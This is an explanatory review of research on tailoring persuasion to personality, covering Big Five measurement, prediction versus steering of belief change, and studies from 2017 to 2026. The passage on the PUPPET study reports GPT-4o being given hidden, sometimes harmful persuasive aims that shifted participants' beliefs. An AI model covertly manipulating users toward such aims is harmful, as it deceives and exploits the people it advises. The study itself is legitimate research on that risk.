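# Persuasion Tailored to Personality by Machines: Prediction, Effectiveness and Ethics

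## What does it mean to tailor persuasion to a personality?

Personality tailoring means changing a persuasive message to suit the recipient's personality. Advertisers, political campaigns and health services have an interest in it. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it easier because they can write a separate version of a message for each type of recipient, or for each individual. Researchers study two questions that are easily confused: whether knowing someone's personality helps a machine predict how that person's beliefs will change, and whether it helps the machine change them.

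*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of tailored persuasion. The researchers asked GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, to "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic", and then to write one for someone "reserved and quiet". The instructions contained nothing else about the reader. The researchers took the adjectives from a standard personality questionnaire and made a few of them kinder, describing a disagreeable person as "competitive" instead of "quarrelsome", for example. They showed both ads to 120 people, who also filled in a longer personality questionnaire, and the more extraverted participants tended to prefer the ad for extraverts.

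Each of these ads addresses one trait. Matz and colleagues had originally planned to give ChatGPT a person's whole profile, but the model wrote separate sentences for openness, extraversion and conscientiousness, so they went back to one trait per ad.

Personality is only one kind of information that a persuader might use. *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, an article in the business school magazine Kellogg Insight, distinguishes three kinds of information: demographic, behavioural (the ads people click on, what they post) and psychological, which includes values and political ideology as well as personality traits. It suggests that demographic information may be too broad to be very useful. A chatbot that uses only someone's age, gender and party is personalising its message but not tailoring it to a personality, and a result about one kind of data doesn't apply to the other.

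### The Big Five and their questionnaires

Personality in this research nearly always means the Big Five, five broad traits on which everyone has a score:

- openness: imagination and a liking for variety
- conscientiousness: organisation and a sense of responsibility
- extraversion: sociability and assertiveness
- agreeableness: trust and tolerance towards others
- neuroticism: a tendency to anxiety and other negative emotions (some questionnaires score its opposite, emotional stability)

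Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann (2003), in *A very brief measure of the Big-Five personality domains*, describe the Big Five as a hierarchy. Extraversion, for example, is at the top level, sociability is one of several narrower facets beneath it, and specific traits such as "talkative" are beneath those. They call the Big Five the most widely used model of personality but note that not every psychologist accepts it.

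The same paper introduced the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, or TIPI, which takes about a minute to fill in. On the printed form, the University of Texas' *Ten-Item Personality Inventory-(TIPI)*, respondents rate how well ten pairs of adjectives describe them, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). Each trait has two items, one for each end of the scale. If someone answers 6 to "extraverted, enthusiastic" and 3 to "reserved, quiet", the scorer reverses the 3 by subtracting it from 8, then averages the resulting 5 with the 6 to get an extraversion score of 5.5. Among the 1,813 Texas undergraduates who supplied the norms, the mean extraversion score was 4.44 and the standard deviation (a measure of spread around the mean) was 1.45, so this person is about 0.7 standard deviations more extraverted than the average student.

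Matz and colleagues used the BFI-2-S, a 30-statement questionnaire that works in the same way but has more items per trait. In the scoring key that UC San Diego hosts, extraversion has six items: two each for sociability, assertiveness and energy level. The BFI-2-S is still a short form, and its developers recommend the full version for most studies because it is more reliable and more valid, according to Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* page.

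Reliability is the consistency of a score. One way to estimate it is to give the same people the same questionnaire again later and correlate the two sets of scores. Another is to check whether the items for a trait agree with each other, which psychologists summarise with Cronbach's alpha. For $k$ items whose average correlation is $\bar r$, the standardised form of alpha is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}.$$

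Two items that correlate at 0.4 give an alpha of 0.57, and six such items give 0.80. The TIPI's two items per trait therefore put it at a disadvantage, and its alphas run from 0.40 for agreeableness to 0.73 for emotional stability. Gosling and colleagues accepted low alphas so that the items could cover different parts of a trait instead of repeating each other. They recommend judging the TIPI by its retest correlation, which averaged 0.72 after six weeks. Matz and colleagues found higher values for the BFI-2-S, with alphas between 0.77 and 0.90 and an average retest correlation of 0.88 after six to nine months.

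An unreliable trait score makes the trait's relationships with other variables look weaker than they are. If a trait truly correlates at 0.30 with some outcome, and the trait score has a reliability of 0.72, researchers can expect to observe a correlation of $0.30\times\sqrt{0.72}$, or about 0.25, even if they measure the outcome perfectly. When messages are tailored using an unreliable score, some people will also get the message meant for the other end of the scale.

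### Predicting a change and causing one

A machine can predict belief change by estimating what a person will believe after reading a message, given who they are and their prior stance (the position they held beforehand). To steer belief change, it must choose the available message that will move that person furthest. Steering is harder to study because nobody can directly observe how far the same person would have moved after reading a different message. Experimenters therefore assign messages at random and compare groups.

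A trait can be useful for prediction and useless for steering. To see why, let $t$ be a person's extraversion, measured in standard deviations from the average, and let $m$ be $+1$ if the person reads an ad written for extraverts and $-1$ if the person reads an ad written for introverts. A simple model of belief change is

$$\text{change} = a + b\,t + c\,m + d\,t\,m + \text{noise}.$$

Here $b$ captures persuadability, or how far messages in general tend to move people. If $b$ is positive, extraverts move further whatever they read. The term $c$ is the advantage one ad has with everybody, and $d$ is the trait-by-message interaction, or how the message that works best differs between people with different traits.

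Showing the same person the extravert ad instead of the introvert ad increases the expected change by $2(c + d\,t)$, which doesn't depend on $b$. So a trait that acts only through $b$ improves a forecast but doesn't help in choosing the words. Even if $d$ is non-zero, the same ad is still best for nearly everyone when $c$ is large compared with $d$.

The invented numbers below show the difference, in points of movement on some opinion scale.

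| | Extravert reads extravert ad | Extravert reads introvert ad | Introvert reads extravert ad | Introvert reads introvert ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadability only | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Persuadability and interaction | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

In both rows extraverts move 5 points on average and introverts move 2, so the trait score is informative in both. But with persuadability only, the extravert ad is the best choice for everyone and the advertiser can ignore personality when writing. With an interaction, giving each person the matching ad raises the average movement from 3.5 points to 4.5. (Persuadability still has a commercial use, which is deciding whom to contact. It just doesn't help with what to say to them.)

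Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023), in *A Persuadable Type?*, studied persuadability on its own. They gave the TIPI to 1,199 Americans and asked for their opinions, on a scale from 0 to 10, on slowing the economy to counter climate change and on free trade. Each respondent then read a counterargument to the side they had taken and answered again. About 43% moved towards the counterargument on each issue. More conscientious people moved somewhat less, but this effect was significant only when the researchers pooled the two issues. The researchers had expected agreeable people to be easier to persuade, but found that agreeable people who moved were less likely to cross to the other side. The counterarguments depended on the respondent's stance and not on personality, so these findings are evidence about $b$ but not about $d$.

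One experiment can show both a main effect and an interaction. When Matz and colleagues showed each of 320 participants one of the two iPhone ads, extraverts were willing to pay more for the phone whichever ad they saw, but participants' ratings of the ads depended on whether the ad matched their personality. The price result may not mean that extraverts are easier to persuade. Nobody named a price before reading the ad, so extraverts may already have been willing to spend more on phones.

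There are psychological reasons to expect an interaction, and reasons to doubt that it will be large. A matched message may seem more relevant, so the recipient pays attention to it. It may be easier to process because its style is familiar, and people tend to trust what reads smoothly. It may also fit the recipient's motives. *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Płudowski and colleagues, 2024) gathers earlier research suggesting that conscientious people respond to talk of achievement and that people high in neuroticism respond to words of worry and sadness, though its own experiment measured the words that 19 models produced, not how people reacted to them. But recipients may notice the tailoring and resent it. Matz and colleagues told ChatGPT not to mention personality traits in an ad for a weekend in Rome, and one version still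 ended with an invitation to "experience the extraverted side of life!" Tailoring may also push out better material, since a short ad about nightlife and new friends has less room for the price or the hotel, which might have persuaded everybody.

### What the experiments compare and measure

Many experiments compare a matched message, written for the recipient's own trait level, with a mismatched one, written for the opposite level. The iPhone study put one ad at each end of an 11-point scale, and participants marked which they preferred and by how much. This removes differences in how much people like iPhones or how generously they rate, and it makes an interaction easier to detect. But it is a poor measure of what tailoring adds because, as Matz and colleagues acknowledge, a gap between the two ads can mean that matching helps or that mismatching hurts. If introverts would rate both the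 introvert ad and a plain ad 5 but the extravert ad 3, the gap is two points even though tailoring has added nothing.

Comparing a matched message with a generic one is closer to the choice an advertiser faces. In a later study, Matz and colleagues invited back people whose profiles they already had and used ChatGPT to write an ad for each person's most unusual trait. Someone at the 40th percentile for openness, the 70th for extraversion and the 15th for conscientiousness would get an ad for a person low in conscientiousness. The researchers produced the generic ads with the same kind of prompt but didn't describe a reader. The result of such a comparison depends a lot on how good the generic message is. An ad written from a one-line request is fairly easy to beat, and the best available untailored message would be harder.

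The remaining comparison is between a machine's tailored message and a human's work. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) compared ads that a language model had tailored to openness or neuroticism with ads by human experts, and the 400 participants favoured the model's ads by 51.1% to 48.9%. If both the machine and the human tailor their messages, this kind of comparison shows which of them writes better, but not whether tailoring works. If only the machine has the profile and its message wins, the effect of the profile can't be separated from the effect of the machine's general writing skill.

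Studies also differ in what they count as success. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of studies that appeared between January 2022 and October 2025, defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to change attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction. It separates direct evidence of such a change from proxies for it. One proxy is perceived persuasiveness, the recipient's own rating of how convincing a message is, for instance agreement with the statement "This is a persuasive ad". Belief change is the difference between the positions a person states before and after the message.

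How persuasive people rate an argument can differ from how much it changes their beliefs. In the experiment by Nai and colleagues, conscientious people rated the counterarguments as more reasonable than others did but changed their beliefs less. Extraverts rated them as less reasonable, but those who did change their beliefs were more likely to switch sides altogether. A study that collects only ratings could therefore rank recipients by persuadability in reverse order. Measuring belief change has a different weakness, because asking a question twice can shift the answer without any persuasion. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the change in a control group that answers twice but reads nothing relevant.

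The sizes of all these effects come in a handful of units:

- A percentage point is a difference of one between two percentages, so a rise in support from 40% to 46% is 6 percentage points; Noels and colleagues cite a large study in which a single message from a language model moved policy attitudes by about that much compared with controls.
- A standardised coefficient, written β, is the number of standard deviations by which an outcome differs when a predictor is one standard deviation higher and the other variables in the model stay the same.
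- A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and its square is the share of variance they have in common (9% for r = 0.3).
- F1 scores a program that sorts people into categories, such as those who will change their minds and those who won't: it is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of the program's positive calls that are correct and $R$ is the share of true cases that it finds.
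- Root mean squared error scores a program that predicts a number: it is the square root of the average squared miss, so that misses of 1, 1 and 5 points give an error of 3, and lower is better.

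## Did personality scores improve the first programs that predicted belief change?

Before the 2026 studies used language models to predict belief change, researchers tried much simpler programs. In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) gave one such program people's Big Five scores and found that its predictions improved. The improvement was mostly small, and the study's design does not rule out explanations other than personality.

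### Three kinds of argument

Lukin and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave 637 of them the TIPI. The workers' average scores were close to the published norms. The researchers took this as a sign that the sample represented the general public, but those norms come from the Texas undergraduates tested by Gosling and colleagues.

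Each worker answered a question such as "Should the death penalty be allowed?" by moving a slider between −5 (no) and 5 (yes). The other topics were abortion, gun control, gay marriage, evolution and climate change. The workers then read a text and moved the slider again with the text still in view. Some read a balanced summary of both sides from the website ProCon.org. Others read a short exchange from an online debating forum in which one user answers another. Annotators had already rated these exchanges from −5 (emotional) to 5 (factual), and the researchers used only those rated near either end. In one factual exchange, a user replies that the drugs for an execution cost Texas only $86.08. In an emotional one, a user argues that someone who breaks into a home and threatens the family deserves serious injury.

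Participants gave 5,185 responses: 3,185 to summaries, 1,020 to factual exchanges and 980 to emotional exchanges. The average change was about half a point. Summaries produced more change than either kind of exchange. People who started within half a point of either end of the scale moved less than the rest (0.43 against 0.51).

These averages probably don't account for the direction of the change, because a balanced summary has no side to move people towards. If so, they would be above zero even if everyone had just put the slider in a slightly different place the second time. No control group answered twice without reading anything, so it's hard to know how much of the half-point change came from persuasion.

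### How the program made its predictions

The program had to predict which of three classes a response belonged to. To define the classes, the researchers standardised the changes in belief by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then cut them at one standard deviation above and below the mean. "Low" means a large move towards "no" (not a small change), "High" means a large move towards "yes", and "Medium" is everything in between. If changes had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.9, a person who went from 1.0 to 2.2 would be High, one who went from 1.0 to −0.2 would be Low, and one who went from 1.0 to 1.5 would be Medium.

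If the changes follow a bell curve, about 68% of them are Medium, and a program could be right 68% of the time by always answering "Medium". The researchers therefore balanced the data so that each class had the same number of responses, and guessing would be right only 33% of the time. Balancing makes programs easier to compare, but it also makes large changes about twice as common as they were among the real responses, so the accuracy figures don't apply to an ordinary audience.

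The researchers used Naive Bayes, a simple method that learns how each feature is distributed within each class (for example, how open the people in the High class tend to be). For a new response with features $x_1,\dots,x_K$, it computes

$$P(\text{class}\mid x_1,\dots,x_K)\;\propto\;P(\text{class})\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(x_k\mid\text{class})$$

and picks the class with the highest value. It's "naive" because it assumes that the features are independent of each other within a class. Lukin and colleagues also tried three other methods but reported only Naive Bayes, because its scores were the most consistent.

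They tested the program with ten-fold cross-validation, which means they split the responses into ten parts (folds), trained the program on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every fold.

The program without personality scores still used each person's prior stance and whether it was near an end of the scale. For the exchanges, it also used how factual or emotional the text was. This is a sensible baseline because it tests what personality adds to information that is easier to get. Lukin and colleagues credit the argument itself for the baseline's success over chance, but prior stance could explain much of it, since someone already at 5 can only move towards "no".

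### What the trait scores added

The table gives the F1 score for each version of the program, with its accuracy in brackets.

| Traits the program knew | Balanced summaries | Factual exchanges | Emotional exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 (57%) | 0.46 (49%) | 0.44 (53%) |
| All five | 0.52 (58%) | 0.49 (50%) | 0.56 (56%) |
| Openness | 0.52 (58%) | 0.46 (46%) | 0.51 (56%) |
| Conscientiousness | 0.51 (58%) | 0.46 (48%) | 0.48 (53%) |
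| Extraversion | 0.49 (58%) | 0.44 (48%) | 0.44 (49%) |
| Agreeableness | 0.50 (58%) | 0.49 (51%) | 0.48 (52%) |
| Neuroticism | 0.47 (57%) | 0.43 (47%) | 0.44 (53%) |

Adding all five traits raised F1 for all three kinds of text, and Lukin and colleagues report that each gain was statistically significant. For emotional exchanges, F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.56, but accuracy rose by only three percentage points, so the program would get about 560 of 1,000 predictions right instead of 530. For summaries and factual exchanges, it would get about 10 more right per 1,000.

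F1 can rise much faster than accuracy when a program starts using an answer it had rarely given. Suppose a program classifies 300 responses, 100 from each class, and answers "Medium" only 16 times. It gets 78 right in each of the outer classes but only 2 in the middle one. Its accuracy is 53% (158 correct), but its average F1 over the three classes is 0.44 because its F1 for Medium is close to zero. If another program gives each answer 100 times and gets 56 right in every class, its accuracy is 56% (168 correct) and its average F1 is 0.56. These counts are invented, but they reproduce the published F1 and accuracy for emotional exchanges, and the two programs differ by only ten correct answers. Lukin and colleagues don't give results for each class, so the actual reason for the jump in F1 is unknown.

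Adding scores for a single trait often made the predictions worse. Neuroticism scores lowered F1 from 0.51 to 0.47 for summaries and from 0.46 to 0.43 for factual exchanges, and extraversion scores also lowered it for both. Openness scores helped with summaries and emotional exchanges but left F1 unchanged for factual exchanges, where accuracy fell by three percentage points. Agreeableness scores raised F1 for emotional exchanges from 0.44 to 0.48, which the researchers count as a significant improvement, although accuracy fell from 53% to 52%.

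### Could the gains come from something else?

Lukin and colleagues describe their results as predictions about people who were not in the training data. But they don't mention keeping all of one person's responses in the same fold. No more than 637 people gave the 5,185 responses, so the average person gave at least eight, and a random split would often put the same person in both the training and the test data.

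*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* gives a simple example of why this matters. One healthy person always walks at 1.0 metres per second and another at 0.4, while two people with Parkinson's disease always walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A program trained on nine recordings of the slow healthy person will classify the tenth correctly, because nobody else walks at exactly 0.4. It classifies these four people correctly by recognising each of them, but does no better than chance on a new person. The same problem can occur with real data. In *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, splitting the data by recording instead of by person significantly inflated the program's performance.

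A TIPI profile could identify a person in a similar way. Each of the five traits has 13 possible scores, which allows 371,293 profiles, so probably few of the 637 workers shared one. Naive Bayes processes each trait separately, so it isn't very good at recognizing people by their whole profile, and the effect may have been small. But only the versions with trait scores could benefit from recognizing people this way, so any such benefit would look like a gain from personality.

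The significance tests also overstate the evidence. Lukin and colleagues ran paired t-tests on the ten fold scores, which assume the scores are independent, but any two of the ten training sets share eight of their nine folds. According to *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, this kind of test produces somewhat too many false positives. Nobody can remove the problem completely because, as *Time for a change* (2016) explains, the correlation between folds can't be estimated from the data without bias.

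A common correction, which *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes, makes the standard error larger. With $R$ differences between two programs, whose mean is $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$, the corrected statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{R}+\dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}}.$$

The ordinary test leaves out the second fraction. With ten folds that fraction is 1/9, so the corrected t is smaller by a factor of about 1.45. If the published p-values come from ordinary t-tests, the correction changes them as follows:

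- summaries: from 0.001 to about 0.009
- factual exchanges: from 0.0002 to about 0.003
- emotional exchanges: from 0.00001 to about 0.0002

There were 18 comparisons with the baseline (six sets of traits for each of three kinds of text), so a Bonferroni correction lowers the usual significance threshold of 0.05 to 0.0028. The p-value for the gain with emotional exchanges is well below that threshold, the one for factual exchanges is close to it, and the one for summaries is above it. Lukin and colleagues did apply a Bonferroni correction, but it isn't clear whether the p-values they print already include it. If they do, all three gains are significant. So chance is unlikely to explain the result with emotional exchanges, but overlap between the people in the training and test data still could.

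### Were open people easier to persuade?

Lukin and colleagues conclude that conscientious, open and agreeable people were more convinced by emotional arguments. An improvement in F1 can't establish this, because F1 measures how well the program sorts responses, not who moved further. If open people barely moved after reading emotional exchanges while everyone else moved a lot, high openness would help the program identify Medium responses, and F1 would go up. F1 would also go up if open people moved towards "yes" on gay marriage and others moved equally far towards "no".

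Lukin and colleagues don't report how much people's beliefs changed at each level of openness, or whether that pattern differed between emotional and factual exchanges. So the study is some evidence that personality traits help predict belief change, but very little evidence that the effect of an emotional or factual message depends on a person's traits.

Later papers have nevertheless repeated the claim about open people as an established finding. Researchers should be able to check it, because UC Santa Cruz provides the data on request (*The Persuasion and Personality Corpus*, 2017). A reanalysis could keep each person's data in a single fold and report the average changes directly.

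### Personality and charity appeals

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) looked for trait-by-message interactions more directly in *Persuasion for Good*. They paired Mechanical Turk workers for online chats and randomly assigned one of each pair to persuade the other to donate part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. Everyone had filled in a 25-question Big Five questionnaire beforehand. The researchers collected 1,017 conversations, and 545 of the people being persuaded donated. The outcome was therefore a real decision about money, not a stated belief, and the two can differ. In the conversations that the researchers studied most closely, 88 of the 236 people who agreed to donate gave nothing.

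More agreeable people were more likely to donate. Each extra point of agreeableness went with odds of donating about 1.8 times as high (a logistic regression coefficient of 0.58). Nobody said before the chat whether they intended to donate, so agreeable people may be more generous whether or not anyone tries to persuade them.

To study tailoring, Wang and colleagues labelled the persuaders' sentences in 300 conversations with ten strategies, such as emotional appeals, logical appeals and questions about the other person's experiences. Using data from 252 people, they estimated coefficients for how the effect of each strategy varied with each trait. These coefficients correspond to $d$ in the model of belief change given earlier, except that the outcome is a donation. A positive coefficient means the strategy worked better with people who scored higher on the trait.

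| Trait | Strategy | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Emotional appeal | 0.54 |
| Neuroticism | Logical appeal | 0.43 |
| Neuroticism | Question about personal experience | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | Question about whether they know the charity | −1.34 |
| Agreeableness | Question about their views on the task | −0.82 |

These five coefficients are significant at the 0.05 level but not at 0.01. Wang and colleagues tested 50 combinations of trait and strategy, and chance alone would make two or three of them significant at 0.05. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.001, which none of the five meets. Wang and colleagues warn against reading too much into the interactions until they have labelled more conversations.

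The persuaders also chose their own strategies as they went along, a problem that more conversations wouldn't solve. Wang and colleagues noticed this with information about how to donate, which was associated with more donations overall. The information may have persuaded people, or people who had already decided to donate may have asked for it. The same problem could create an apparent interaction between strategy and personality. If extraverts who like the charity respond warmly, and persuaders react with more emotional appeals, those appeals will seem to work especially well on extraverts. An experiment would have to assign the strategies at random to rule this out.

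### Learning from how people responded before

Al-Khatib, Völske and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Personal Characteristics of Debaters for Predicting Persuasiveness*, looked for signs of persuadability in people's past behaviour. They used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give an award to any reply that changes their mind. They estimated posters' traits from the words in their earlier Reddit posts and tried to predict who would give no award. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a program rates a random poster who gave no award as more resistant than a random poster who gave one, so 0.5 is chance. Predictions from the estimated traits scored 0.62 to 0.64 on two datasets, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for predictions from the words of the opinion post.

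But none of the Big Five traits had a correlation above 0.08 with resistance, so each explained less than 1% of the variance. Al-Khatib and colleagues suggest that the traits matter only in combination. Another possibility is that the other word-based measures in their trait profiles, such as how "genuine" or "adventurous" someone's writing seems, provided most of the profiles' predictive power.

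In *Persuasiveness of News Editorials depending on Ideology and Personality*, El Baff, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2020) divided 24 readers of New York Times editorials into two personality groups and trained separate programs to predict how the editorials affected each group. The readers had reported whether an editorial challenged their view, reinforced it or had no effect. For the more neurotic group, the best program reached an F1 score of 0.39, compared with 0.34 for random guessing. For the other group, no program did significantly better than guessing.

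Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022), in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, did without personality data altogether. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions from nothing but the answers. Kornilova and colleagues treated people as the students and arguments as the questions. In the fuller version of their model, the probability that person $i$ responds to argument $j$ is

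$$P(y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_i\phi_j-\beta_j)}}.$$

Here $\beta_j$ is how hard the argument is to accept in general, and the model estimates it from the argument's features, such as its style. It learns $\alpha_i$, a single number for each person, from that person's past responses. $\phi_j$ is how strongly the response to this argument depends on $\alpha_i$. If $\beta_j=0$ and $\phi_j=1$, someone with $\alpha_i=1$ has a 73% chance of responding and someone with $\alpha_i=-1$ has a 27% chance. If $\phi_j=-1$, the two percentages swap. A persuader with both arguments could therefore get more people to respond by choosing between them for each person, without knowing anyone's personality.

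The researchers tested this on about two million responses to emails from advocacy groups asking people to take actions such as contacting their legislators. The model predicted 78.1% of the responses correctly, compared with 71.0% for guesses based on how often each person had responded before. On a debating website, it predicted which side a voter would favour 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The values of $\alpha_i$ for the website's voters clearly separated liberals from conservatives, so the most important difference between people seems to have been political.

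Kornilova and colleagues compared $\alpha_i$ with Big Five scores only for the 24 editorial readers, using a simpler version of the model in which $\phi_j$ is always 1. The correlation was −0.57 for extraversion and −0.34 for openness, and only the one for extraversion was significant at 0.05. With so few readers, the 95% confidence interval for extraversion runs from about −0.79 to −0.21. It is also unclear whether extraverts were easier or harder to influence. Kornilova and colleagues interpret a high $\alpha_i$ as resistance, which would make extraverts easier to influence, but in their published equation a high $\alpha_i$ makes a response more likely.

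This approach works only for people whose past responses are on record. Kornilova and colleagues included only voters who had judged at least 10 debates and email recipients with at least 15 emails. A questionnaire like the TIPI can be given to anyone, so trait scores might still be useful when there are no past responses to learn from.

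## Do current language models predict belief change better when given a trait profile?

The programs in the previous section used only crude information about each argument, such as how emotional it was. A language model can read the full argument and, after a conversation, everything the person wrote in reply. In 2026, two research groups tested whether adding a profile that included personality improved predictions based on this text, and neither found a consistent gain. A third group found that agreeable and extraverted people reported more opinion change, but that finding depends heavily on how the researchers measured change and tested their program.

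### Predicting the outcome of 1,035 conversations

To build the PUPPET dataset for *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked 1,035 people in the US and UK to get everyday advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Each participant filled in a long questionnaire and chose a question for the chatbot, such as "Should I start investing?", then rated a related statement from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree). For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk. Participants rated the statement again after five to ten exchanges with the chatbot.

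The researchers randomly gave GPT-4o one of six sets of instructions. Four included a choice of persuasion tactics and a hidden aim, which was either harmful (such as serving a company's commercial interests) or in the user's interest. The other two told GPT-4o to give balanced advice. Each kind of aim had a personalised version, which included the participant's profile, and a generic version.

Four models then predicted each participant's second rating from the transcript, the statement and the first rating, both with and without the participant's profile. The table shows how well the predicted shifts matched the real ones, with the result without the profile first.

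| Model | Correlation | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 → 0.453 | 19.98 → 20.15 | 14.33 → 14.30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 → 0.410 | 21.26 → 20.88 | 15.87 → 15.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.436 → 0.430 | 21.92 → 21.36 | 16.55 → 15.89 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.384 → 0.424 | 21.29 → 20.84 | 15.64 → 15.25 |

The profile hardly changed the correlation for three of the models. DeepSeek's correlation rose by 0.04, which raised the variance its predictions shared with the real shifts from 15% to 18%. Shen and colleagues don't report a significance test for this gain, and DeepSeek with the profile had a lower correlation than GPT-4o or Llama without it.

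The errors improved a little more than the correlations did. Both of Llama's errors fell in Shen and colleagues' table when it had the profile, although they describe it as slightly worse on every measure. If a model has been overestimating everyone's shift, predicting smaller shifts can reduce its errors without raising the correlation, because it is still no better at telling who will shift more. The profile also lowered all four models' predicted ratings by an average of 0.3 to 1.1 points. This helped Gemini and Llama, which had been predicting too high, but not GPT-4o or DeepSeek, which had been predicting too low.

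### How good were the predictions?

All these errors are large. The real shifts had a standard deviation of 22.4 points, so predicting the average shift for everyone would give a root mean squared error of 22.4. GPT-4o's error was only about 11% lower. Predicting that nobody changes their mind would give a mean absolute error of 15.7 points, the average size of the shifts. Llama's mean absolute error was higher than this with or without the profile, and Gemini's was higher without the profile.

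The correlations may owe a lot to the first rating. Let $x$ be a person's first rating, $y$ the second and $p$ the model's prediction of the second. The researchers correlated the predicted shift, $p-x$, with the real shift, $y-x$. Both contain $-x$, so they can correlate even if the prediction contains no information. Suppose a program ignores the transcript and predicts a second rating of 50 for everybody. If the ratings have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ before and after the conversation, and the shifts have standard deviation $\sigma_\Delta$, then

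$$\text{corr}(50-x,\;y-x)=\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{2\sigma}.$$

Ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 28.9. With shifts of the size in this study, the program's correlation would be $22.4/57.7$, or about 0.39, roughly what DeepSeek achieved without the profile. The program's predictions would be far off because they exaggerate how much people move. A straight line fitted to the first ratings would correct this and reduce the root mean squared error to about 20.6, lower than every model's except GPT-4o's.

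The even spread is an assumption, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Shen and colleagues don't report how well the first rating alone predicts the shift, although anyone could calculate this from their published data. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much the models learned from the conversations, let alone from the profiles.

The study also can't isolate the value of trait scores, because it never tested them alone. The profile combined the Big Five with age, ethnicity, income, hobbies, moral values, life goals and attitudes to AI, and distracting details might have cancelled out a small benefit from the traits. Trait scores also add less when the model already has the transcript. If agreeable people tend to go along with a chatbot, their replies already show it. A persuader who is planning what to say has no transcript yet, so a profile might be more useful at that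 stage.

### Did the personalised conversations change beliefs more?

Shen and colleagues had the data to answer this question, but they don't report the answer in the main text or the appendices. The appendices report that GPT-4o followed its instructions. Human annotators read 17 of the conversations and rated how personalised they were on a scale up to 5. Conversations from the personalised conditions with a hidden aim scored 3.83, compared with 2.00 for the generic ones. A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move towards the harmful belief, but this figure combines the personalised and generic conditions.

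The appendices also report that the four models' accuracy in predicting the shifts did not differ significantly between personalised and generic conversations. This comparison doesn't show whether personalised conversations produced larger shifts. GPT-4o made its best predictions for personalised conversations with a harmful aim (a correlation of 0.54), while all four models did worst on personalised conversations with a helpful aim (0.18 to 0.34).

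Even a direct comparison of belief change would be hard to interpret, because the personalised instructions included the participant's first rating as well as the profile, and the generic instructions included neither. If personalised conversations did change beliefs more, the difference might be due to GPT-4o having the first rating rather than the profile.

### Simulating 391 readers

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used newer models and single texts instead of conversations. They recruited 391 people whose age, gender and ethnicity were representative of the UK. Participants gave their opinion on a universal basic income, on deciding football matches by penalty shootout and on weight-loss drugs, using a five-point scale from −2 to 2. They then read three comments from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView and answered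 again. The comments they saw were randomly chosen to be mostly in favour, mostly against or more neutral. At the end, participants filled in a ten-item Big Five questionnaire.

Six models then had to answer as each participant would. They received the participant's demographics, trait scores, prior stance and familiarity with the topic, along with the same comments. On average, their predictions of the second answer were off by 0.64 points (Gemini 3 Flash) to 0.90 points (Llama 3.3 70B). The models changed their simulated opinions more often than the participants changed theirs, but by smaller amounts.

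Pohl and colleagues removed the personal details and ran three of the models again to find out whether the details had helped. The table gives the average human answer minus the average simulated answer, so a value near zero means a model's answers were, on average, neither too high nor too low.

| Information about the participant | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics and traits | 0.055 | 0.118 | 0.011 |
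| Traits only | 0.083 | 0.112 | −0.003 |
| Demographics only | 0.060 | 0.117 | 0.055 |
| Neither | 0.073 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

All versions still included the prior stance and familiarity with the topic. Removing the traits made almost no difference for Qwen and Llama. It made GPT-5-Mini less accurate overall, but removing the demographics as well restored its accuracy, which would be strange if the traits contained useful information.

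This is a weak test of whether traits help to predict what individuals will do, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a model's answer is one point too high for one person and one point too low for another, the average difference is zero. With the full profile, GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average difference of the six models but the second-largest average error for individuals (0.82 points). Trait scores could reduce the individual errors without visibly changing the figures in the table.

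Pohl and colleagues also looked for effects of personality in the human data by fitting a statistical model that predicted each change in opinion from the person's traits, demographics, prior stance and familiarity with the topic. None of the five trait coefficients reached twice its standard error. With 1,173 changes from 391 people, a correlation of somewhere between 0.06 and 0.1 would have been enough, so any straightforward effect of a trait must have been small.

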